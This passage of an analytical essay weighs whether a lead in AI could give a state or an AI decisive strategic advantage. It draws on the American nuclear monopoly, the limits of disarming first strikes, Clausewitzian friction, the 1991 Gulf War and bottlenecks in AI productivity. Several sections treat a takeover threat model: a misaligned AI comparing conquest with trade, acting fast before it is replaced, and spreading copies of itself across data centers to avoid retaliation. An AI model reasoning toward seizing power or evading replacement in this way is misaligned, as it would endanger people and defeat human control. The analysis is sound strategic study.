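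The proposed remedies conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers in remote places and an understanding that nobody will fortify them, so that sabotage stays effective and causes fewer deaths. Mazarr wants governments to promise not to attack one another's AI, and to hide, disperse and harden their own. His plan would make war by miscalculation less likely, but would also protect a leader that broke its promise.

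Neither government seems close to acting on such fears. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and will stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If those experts are wrong about the pace, China could be late to recognize the danger.

### Trade instead of conquest

A strong AI might have little reason to provoke a coalition. Barnett argues that it would usually do better to work, trade and compromise under the law, as powerful people and companies mostly do now. War destroys things the winner could have used, and the AI could lose. If humans were too weak to threaten the AI, it would gain little by defeating them. He expects many competing AIs, and notes that one person, firm or country rarely holds as much as 80 percent of the wealth or power in any field.

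The choice can be put as an inequality. An AI gains by attacking only if

*p* × *W* − *c* > *T*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *W* is what it would own after victory, *c* is the cost of the war, and *T* is what it could get by trading. Let *W* be 100 and *c* be 10. If trade would bring it 80, it needs better than a 90 percent chance of winning. If the law let it keep only 20, a chance just above 30 percent would do.

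Barnett's critics argue that *T* could be low. A government might tax away or seize an AI's earnings, and its developer might replace it with a newer model within a year. A misaligned AI with a temporary edge would then have to use it quickly. Others say that if *W* included the resources of space, it could be so large that a ruinous war on Earth would hardly matter. Humans could also remain a threat by building another AI with different aims. Barnett thinks that giving AIs legal rights would raise *T*, and that his critics wrongly assume the AIs would act as one group.

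However, the law can protect *T* only as long as someone can enforce it. Barnett's peaceful world therefore depends on a balance of power among AIs, so his argument is stronger as a reason not to start a war against near-equals than as a reason to feel safe from an AI that has no near-equals.

A state with a large lead faces a similar choice. Delaney points out in the IAPS article that even if the United States could defeat China, it might lose trade in the confrontation and divert resources from an economy that AI was expanding very rapidly. The United States might prefer to avoid confrontation and get rich, but China would still have to decide whether to rely on that preference lasting.

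### How much time rivals have

Rivals have to notice a dangerous lead, agree on a response and carry it out before the lead matures. Suppose that noticing takes them 9 months, agreeing takes 12, and building a comparable AI together takes another 12. They would need 33 months, which is too long if the lead matures in 24. A single saboteur wouldn't need anyone's agreement. If it also took 9 months to notice the lead and then 3 to prepare an attack, it could act after 12.

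Rapid progress leaves rivals less time to form a coalition, and secrecy leaves them even less because they learn of the race later. Secrecy would be easiest if the decisive advance were an algorithm that ran on existing chips, because a leader can hide an algorithm more easily than a giant data center.

Rivals can agree to act more quickly once a leader's intent is visible. Britain tolerated Hitler's expansion for years, but it promised to defend Poland 16 days after he occupied Prague in March 1939. Divisions then slowed the coalition. That August the Soviet Union accepted a side deal with Germany, and it joined the fight against Hitler only when he attacked it in June 1941. The coalition took almost four more years to win. It could take that long because its factories were outproducing Germany's. If a leader's AI were improving faster than the coalition's, four years might make the coalition's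 position hopeless.

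## Nuclear monopoly and nuclear retaliation

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Those four years are the closest historical test of what a state can do with a large lead in a technology that seems decisive.

### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All of them were unassembled, and a team of 39 needed about two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one base in New Mexico.

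In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated what a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. They also thought it would unite the Soviet people behind their government.

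The United States first tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan under which an international agency would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains, Stalin refused because America and its friends could have outvoted him.

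Others wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive war, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann. Several senior officers agreed, but *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. It quotes President Eisenhower's later objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

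The nuclear monopoly won the United States few concessions from the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviets blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May, after an airlift had kept the city supplied through the winter. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody has shown that Stalin was planning one.

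People still disagree about whether the United States ever held a decisive advantage. One member of Katja Grace's reading group thought the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, and would have responded by taking the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second view, at least up to 1949.

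The American position was stronger a few years later. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs, and the Soviet Union still had little means of hitting American cities. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore dates the period of American advantage from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, so the advantage probably peaked after the monopoly ended. During that period, the United States fought China and North Korea, neither of which had atomic bombs, and settled for a draw.

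American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. By then, weather aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that some senior officials doubted even this evidence, and that a rival's first superintelligence would leave no comparable evidence to collect.

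### Why a holder might hold back

Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly to ask whether an AI would show the same restraint. He gives three main reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it.

People dislike large risks. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it. Suppose someone has 100 units of wealth and values wealth by its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Keeping the 100 is worth 10 to him. An even chance of 300 or nothing is worth only about 8.7 (½ × √300), so he refuses it. An agent that valued every unit equally would accept, because the gamble yields 150 on average, which is more than 100.

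People who seize power together also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can take over and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 may be able to shut out the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the plot has to consider whether he will later be shut out too.

The last reason is that a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s would have been expensive, politically dangerous and morally horrifying. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment adds that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and did not want the world to see them as aggressors.

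Bostrom thinks an AI might share none of these restraints. It could value every additional star or factory equally, act as a single agent, and have no moral objection to killing. The argument is a sound warning, but it depends entirely on the AI's goals and design. An AI whose goals need only modest resources would have no reason to risk everything for more. Copies of one model might also come to disagree or distrust one another once their owners had given them different tasks.

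A state that commands an AI keeps its human restraints, because people still decide whether to attack. Its president can still lose everything, and its generals can still refuse orders. But AI could weaken the restraint that comes from the death and destruction an attack would cause. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone, and Eisenhower's objection would not apply to that. The American record is therefore a better guide to how a government would use a weapon that kills many people than to how it would use one that disarms its rivals without killing.

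### An auction in risk

In 1946 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the United States faced one less restraint than any state with a nuclear-armed rival faces today. Such a state now has to consider its rival's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that can drive away and hide.

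Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of these forces. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it becomes an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can keep bidding after its army has lost.

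Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 each for North Korea and the United States. Staying in power is worth 500 to Kim Jong Un, and removing him is worth 20 to the United States. Kim would accept up to a 50 percent risk of war rather than give in (500 ÷ 1,000). The United States would accept at most 2 percent (20 ÷ 1,000), so it would back down first. Doubling the size of the US army or economy would change none of these numbers. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

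North Korea is an imperfect example because nuclear weapons explain only part of its safety. The country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half century before that. It was allied with China and had enough artillery near Seoul to do terrible damage, as Fearon acknowledges.

In the auction, if AI cut American losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 40, the United States could accept the same 50 percent risk as Kim. Cutting losses that far would require destroying the other side's weapons before launch, shooting them down afterwards, or blocking the launch order.

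### Finding the last warhead

An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find and destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon argues that even with superb analysis, the attack would depend on thousands of machines and people all working as intended. No one could rehearse it against the real target, and the defender could meanwhile add decoys or hide more weapons.

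A small chance of failure for each weapon adds up to a large one overall. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of surviving the attack. The chance that none survives is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

On average, two warheads would survive. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of survival to about 1 in 20,000.

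A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much an attacker would have to gain to make such odds acceptable. Let *π* be the chance that no retaliation gets through, *D* the damage if some does, and *I* the cost of making the attack. The attack breaks even when the prize *V* satisfies *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, so

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

With *D* at 1,000 and *I* at 10, the results for 200 warheads are:

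| Each warhead's chance of getting through | Chance that none does | Prize needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | About 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | About 230 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99% | About 20 |

The middle row lends some support to the proponents' case. If an attack left each warhead a 1 percent chance of survival, and missile defenses stopped nine in ten of the survivors, each warhead would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An imperfect attack and imperfect defenses could therefore do much better together than either could alone, but the attacker would still face an 18 percent chance of losing at least one city.

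In practice, warheads' chances of survival are not independent. If the 200 were in 20 groups of ten that survived or were destroyed together, the chance of destroying them all would rise from 13 to 82 percent, but any failure would leave at least ten warheads. But errors shared across the whole attack hurt the attacker. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has fooled the sensors the whole plan relies on, better missiles cannot raise the chance of complete success above 90 percent.

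Experts also disagree about whether complete success is necessary. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would help little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The formula counts any retaliation as the full 1,000, which matches the academics' view. If a better attack also reduced *D*, the prize needed would fall faster than the table shows.

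### Why more data may not find hidden forces

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist argues that computers cannot be relied on to clear away the fog of war, however much data they receive. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

Some of the data will be wrong, and some of it will be deliberately false. An analyst needs a way to decide which reports to ignore, and he can't get it from the reports alone, because the ones that would support it may be false too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition controlled the sky and defeated Iraq's army in 100 hours, but it struggled to find mobile missile launchers in the desert. Iraq used decoys, and after about 1,500 strikes against its missile forces, the US Air Force's official survey could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

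AI would do better with the same pictures. Winter-Levy says that American satellites and other sensors already produce more data than analysts can read, and that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But defenders can use AI too. Geist calls the systems they might build "fog-of-war machines," which Insight Turkey describes as combining deepfakes, false signals and deceptive radar images. Lin thinks defenders have the better position because they know their own forces and can test a disguise against them, while the attacker has to guess what the disguise will be.

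Geist's second, weaker reason is that combining many kinds of data into one correct picture may take more computing than anyone could ever have. Some arguments of this kind lost their support in October 2026, when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lin himself points out that a typical battlefield may be much easier to analyze than the worst possible one, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. But an approximate answer is less useful against missile submarines than in most of war, because a commander who attacks after finding 19 of 20 may start a war that destroys his country.

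### Shields and severed communications

A perfect missile defense would remove the need to find every weapon first. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, says it would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, separate them from decoys and hit them all within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

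AI could improve interceptors and help tell warheads from decoys. Fearon replies that an opponent can add missiles, make them maneuver unpredictably, or deliver the weapons some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defenses.

A cyberattack on a government's communications networks might stop it from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy finds this threat the hardest to assess because these networks probably have secret weaknesses. Fearon answers that states can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. He adds that disabling communications works only for a while, so the attacker must also destroy the weapons before communications are restored. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister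 that says what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass on authority to launch if its commanders were dead.

Fearon does not claim certainty, and he accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces. Rendall and colleagues raise a more general doubt, that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but a leader deciding whether to launch a first strike needs a reason to expect it to work, and the comparison does not provide one.

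### If AI makes weapons cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against Fearon. Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but he thinks this is because nobody can afford enough of the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors an attacker would need, which are mostly possible to build. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten for the country that leads in AI.

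His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side has to spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defense goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the side without AI would go bankrupt instead.

However, that is a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal. Equal prices might be enough for a leader with a much larger economy, unless the other side could answer with cheap decoys.

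Pimpale supports the tenfold estimate with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. Most of this is office work that AI might take over. If AI did all of it for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so rockets would become two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks this is possible because research, administration and sales also make components expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

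He also expects more accurate missiles to need much smaller warheads. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he considers within the range governments have accepted in other wars. If he is right, more accurate, less destructive weapons would weaken both deterrence and moral restraint. *Against racing to AGI* also raises the possibility that autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads could attack a rival's nuclear forces, making it unclear whether the attacker had crossed the nuclear threshold.

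A country that expected this could build more missiles and submarines, but Pimpale expects it to pay more for each than the leader pays to counter it. It could also sabotage the leader's AI, if it acted early enough, or propose a treaty, though the leader would have little reason to sign. Pimpale gives less weight to defenses that need no advanced technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, dummy trucks and driving the real trucks faster. A rival's better AI would not make any of these much more expensive.

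### Which side adapts faster

The outcome depends partly on whether a threatened state can adapt before the leader is ready. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but even then the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

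AI could open wider gaps. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI delivered a century of progress in a decade, as predicted in a forecast that Rendall and colleagues quote, the submarine would enter service facing detection methods its designers could not have foreseen.

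The leader also has to build things, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see it covering the oceans with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and would have years to respond. Rivals might not notice a software improvement that let the leader find their missiles in data it already had, which makes this the most dangerous case for them. The leader's armed forces would still need time to plan, train and convince themselves that the software was right, and during that time rivals could change their patrols for unrelated reasons and disrupt the plan.

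States may act on the fear of a gap before one exists. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quicker to launch in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects countries that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, although he says it is too early for evidence. That trust may already be weakening. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, Russia and China are all upgrading, and in some cases enlarging, their arsenals to close perceived gaps.

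### Getting one's way without attacking

Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power even if it never fired a missile. In the auction, a rival would know that the country could safely bid higher. But the rival would have to believe that the country could disarm it, and the country could prove this only by revealing methods that the rival might then defeat.

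Nuclear retaliation is also a poor answer to small demands. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a fishing ground or a trade rule, so a state leading in AI could win many such disputes one at a time. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take minor territory from a nuclear power, but he denies that it would help much where the target's vital interests are at stake. According to Winter-Levy, economic pressure and cyberattacks also have a poor record in disputes over vital interests.

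The threat of nuclear retaliation also does not protect every country. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some others have a nuclear ally, but they have to trust it to risk its own cities for theirs, and most countries have no such promise. A state with a capability lead over these unprotected countries would face the older obstacles of resolve, legitimacy and local knowledge, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

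An AI acting for itself would have no cities to lose, although a nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and chip factories it needed. If it had spread copies of itself through data centers in a dozen countries, a government that wanted to retaliate might have to bomb its allies and its own territory.

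## Friction between a plan and its effect

However good its plan, a disarming strike could fail because of a sandstorm, a faulty pump or a misread order. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz called such troubles friction. He compared war to a journey in which a traveler expects to cover the last two stages easily before nightfall. But he finds no fresh horses at the next post, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and is glad to reach a miserable inn. More can go wrong in an army, because it has thousands of people and the least important of them can hold up the rest.

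According to *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004), Clausewitz first used the word "friction" for a different problem, the failure of governments to act on excellent advice. In September 1806 he wrote to his future wife about his teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who had worked out why the armies of revolutionary France kept beating professional ones. Hanover had ignored Scharnhorst's proposed reforms, which threatened the privileges of its nobles. He moved to Prussia, where the army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and could not get his ideas adopted there either. Less than three weeks after the letter, Napoleon crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt.

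### Why technology has not ended friction

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, published the first edition of his study in 1996, when some American officers expected new sensors and networks to let commanders see everything on a battlefield. He argues that friction has three sources that no technology removes. People under stress can absorb only so much, and they make mistakes. The information a commander needs is scattered across many places and minds, so some is always out of reach. Combat is also nonlinear, meaning that a small, unnoticed difference can change the outcome, as in the pinball example.

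On this view, new equipment mostly changes where friction appears. A network that shows a commander the whole battlefield also gives the enemy a way to feed him false information. Gardner (2024) likewise finds in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new technologies seem to reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others and may add new ones.

AI threatens the human part of this argument most. Watts thinks the presence of people is enough to make friction permanent, but software doesn't tire or panic, and robots could replace many of the soldiers who do. The other two sources would remain, because even an army of machines would have to act on incomplete information against an enemy trying to mislead it.

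Watts also holds that the outcome depends on how much friction one side has relative to the other. In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft flew more than 68,000 armed missions and Iraqi aircraft fewer than 1,000, even though the coalition had many breakdowns and mix-ups. This supports the proponents' case, because a superintelligence could win without eliminating friction, as long as its plans could survive the friction that remained.

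### A thousand steps

Suppose that a plan has 1,000 steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each has a 99.9 percent chance. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

Now suppose that the planner can try any failed step once more, and that the second attempt also has an independent 99.9 percent chance. A step then fails only once in a million times, and the chance that the whole plan works is

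(1 − 0.001²)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

A long plan is therefore not hopeless, and an AI could improve its chances a great deal just by arranging good backups. But backups help much less when whatever spoiled the first attempt also spoils the second:

| How often the same cause defeats the second attempt | Chance that all 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Never | 99.9% |
| One time in ten | 90% |
| Half the time | 61% |
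| Always | 37% |

In April 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters, two more than the plan needed, into Iran to rescue hostages from its embassy in Tehran. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of a cracked rotor blade. The other seven flew into a huge dust cloud, which the planners had not prepared the crews for, and one turned back. Another had a hydraulic failure. With five left, the commanders called off the mission. The force had never rehearsed the whole operation together. An AI might have sent ten helicopters or warned about the dust, but it would have had no earlier attempt to learn from.

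The coalition had similar trouble in 1991. Watts reports that on the second and third nights of the air war, more than half of the planned attacks by F-117 stealth aircraft failed or never took place because of low clouds over Baghdad. Sending a second stealth aircraft would not have solved that problem. On February 25, every F-117 mission was canceled because of the weather.

A mistaken belief can hinder a plan even more than bad weather. The coalition wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear program, but by the last days of the war it had identified fewer than half of the sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had switched from plutonium to uranium, which it set out to enrich by three methods at scattered, hidden plants. The coalition had enough bombs to attack each known site repeatedly, but more attacks could not correct its mistaken beliefs about the program.

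A second attempt also requires time, knowledge that the first one failed, and an opponent who has not yet reacted. A hacker who fails to get into one computer can often try another, but a government whose surprise attack fails has lost the surprise. Rehearsing the attack in a simulation would not help if the simulation contained the same wrong assumption as the plan.

A good planner can reduce the number of steps that have to succeed. On D-Day, many American paratroopers landed miles from their drop zones, but the invasion did not depend on every group reaching its target. An AI would probably be good at designing plans that tolerate such failures. It would have less room to do so for a goal that requires complete success, such as destroying every one of a rival's nuclear weapons.

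### What won the Gulf War

Despite its friction, the coalition won the ground war quickly and with few losses. Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to make victories this lopsided possible, credits the coalition's lead in technology, such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. Biddle (1996) argues in *Victory Misunderstood* that the technology had this effect only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes and the coalition's troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

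Better equipment alone does not explain the low American losses. The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without heat-sensing sights or the newest armor, but they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In mock battles at the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units in modern M1A1 tanks almost always lost to a very skilled opposing force that simulated an enemy with T-72s, Iraq's best tank.

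Many Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered, but Biddle estimates that the units that fought had at least 600 tanks, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

He looked closely at the Battle of 73 Easting, named for a line on the map. On February 26, in a sandstorm, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armored vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews seem to have been out of their tanks when the attack began, and some apparently mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters.

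A research institute and the US Army had rebuilt the battle in a computer, which let analysts change one thing at a time and fight it again. The simulated American force had 68 armored vehicles:

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| All, as in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| All | No warning | 5 |
| All | Poor positions | About 2 |
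| All | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No heat-sensing sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No heat-sensing sights or control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| All, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, even with the same technology. Their sights could detect a tank through a sandstorm, but not one that stayed below ground level until the attackers were close and then rose to fire. Biddle concluded that advanced technology acts as a "wedge" between skilled and unskilled armies because it makes mistakes more damaging. It has much less effect when both armies are skilled.

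This weakens Aschenbrenner's example, because an attacker with the same lead could have suffered heavy losses against a better army. But the simulations also give proponents some support, because correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, and few armies avoid every mistake. A superintelligence should be good at finding the mistakes that remain, and it could also supply the attacker's skill.

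The simulations cover one small battle with the weapons of 1991. A larger lead might defeat even a careful defense, since a drone that attacks from above can hit a tank in a hole. The simulations also measure how heavy American losses would have been, not whether Iraq would have kept Kuwait.

The coalition failed to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard, which was one of its main aims. Watts explains that the Marines were to pin the Iraqis down in the east while a larger force swung around from the west to trap them. The Marines planned to reach Kuwait City in three days, but the western force's plan took seven to ten. The western force started early to catch up, but one of its two corps stopped for the first night. The Iraqis began to withdraw before the trap closed. By the fourth day, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, did not know where his leading units were. Enough of the Guard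 escaped to threaten Kuwait again in October 1994. AI would probably help a great deal to prevent this kind of failure, because an army can coordinate its own movements and track them far more easily than an enemy's.

Experts tried hard to predict the coalition's casualties before the war, but according to Biddle, every published forecast was too high, and the best was wrong by a factor of three. The experts knew a lot about both sides' weapons but could not predict how much the difference between them would matter in battle. A government with a capability lead would face the same uncertainty, and its forecasts could be too high or too low.

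### Each innovation draws a counter

Iraq had 43 days to adapt to the coalition's weapons, while Russia and Ukraine have had years to adapt to each other's. Weisiger observes that every innovation in their war has led to others that limit its effects. As drones became more important, both sides developed jammers and put up nets to stop them. Both then began to fly drones on long fiber-optic cables, which jammers can't affect.

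Weisiger adds that any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. He expects no such system to survive for long in a war between well-armed opponents, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its machines. How fast it could replace them would limit what the AGI achieved. Much as Biddle would, he expects AGI to bring large gains over a backward army and smaller ones over an advanced army.

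Proponents can answer that a superintelligence would innovate faster than its rivals could respond. If the leader introduces a new weapon every three months and a rival needs six months to counter each one, the leader always has two weapons that the rival can't yet stop. If the rival needs only two months, the leader has no such weapon for one month in every three. The rival's response time depends partly on the kind of counter. A jammer has to match the signal it blocks, so a leader could defeat it by changing the signal, but a net stops many kinds of drone and needs no AI.

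### From a design to a working force

Someone also has to build each new weapon and teach an army to use it. After the clouds of 1991, the US military developed a kit that guides an ordinary bomb by satellite in any weather. It first used the kit in combat in 1999, against Yugoslavia. The kit solved the problem, but eight years had passed since the war that exposed it. (Russia later found a counter by jamming satellite signals in Ukraine, which made such bombs less accurate.)

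Suppose a new weapon takes three years to design, two to test, three to mass-produce and two to bring into service. An AI that designed it in a day would cut the total only from ten years to seven, whereas one that made every stage five times as fast would cut it to two.

Some of these stages would be hard to speed up that much. Simulations can replace many tests, but testing whether an engine will last 5,000 hours takes about seven months, even if it runs without a break. Engineers can shorten this only by finding a harsher test that gives the same answer. A new factory needs machine tools, electricity and materials, and a missing part can stop the whole line.

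Armies also have to reorganize to get the most from a weapon. In 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, but it spread many of them among its infantry, while Germany concentrated its own in armored divisions with good radios. Robots could learn a new way of fighting overnight from a software update, but the generals and ministers in charge of them might take longer to adapt, as Scharnhorst found.

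Proponents reply that AI would speed up the factories too. Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over physical work, and thinks the economy could then grow by tens of percent a year. The leader could build billions of drones, or thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A single industry has grown by tens of percent a year without AI. The United States built fewer than 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944, an increase of about 65 percent a year. But the aircraft industry could take workers and metal from other industries, which a whole economy cannot do.

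If robots could build complete robot factories, output might even double every year. The table shows how many times larger the leader's economy would become if it started equal to its rival's and the rival grew by 3 percent a year:

| Leader's annual growth | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 percent | 3.8 | 28 | About 760 |

Growth like this would eventually overwhelm any rival that failed to match it. But Aschenbrenner predicts that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and at 30 percent growth the leader would be only about 60 percent ahead by then. Yearly doubling would produce a much larger gap, but nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. A short lead would therefore help most with things that need little manufacturing, such as hacking or finding targets in existing data. Aschenbrenner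 acknowledges that unknown limits and frictions could slow the expansion.

### Code, releases and theorems

Software needs no factories and faces no enemy, but AI's gains there still shrink on the way to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They compared each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced:

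- 17 times as many lines of code
- 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of changes
- 50 percent more projects
- 30 percent more releases, which are finished versions for people to use

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not increase. Either many of the new apps are poor or users have not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

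Demirer and colleagues blame the work that people still do, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product. They model each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, *X*, and human effort, *H*. Their estimates imply that neither can easily replace the other. If the two have equal weight, the stage's output is

*Y* = 1 ÷ ∛(1/(2*X*³) + 1/(2*H*³))

When code (*X*) and human work (*H*) are both 1, output (*Y*) is 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to 1.24, and even an infinite supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. To get past this limit, AI must take over the human work too. Output can then grow as fast as the AI's work does.

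That may already be happening. Autocomplete raised releases by only 10 percent, and the interactive agents that followed raised them by another 20. The study's data end in the first half of 2026, and better models have come out since. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. So its figures are good evidence of a bottleneck, but not of how long it will last.

Mathematics has moved much faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

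In mathematics, failure does little damage and success is easy to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems in October and released results on 372 of them. About 63 percent of the results solve the problem completely, and 27 percent solve special cases. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all 4,000 attempts cost at most about $4 million, less than a modern tank. For 42 percent of the results, the model also supplied a proof that a computer can check step by step. The mistakes hurt nobody, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

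The model's success also did not depend on the cooperation of anyone who might refuse. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work, but the proofs were just as valid. An occupied population that had not asked for its new government could make governing much harder. A proved theorem also stays proved, while an enemy may find a way to counter a new drone within weeks.

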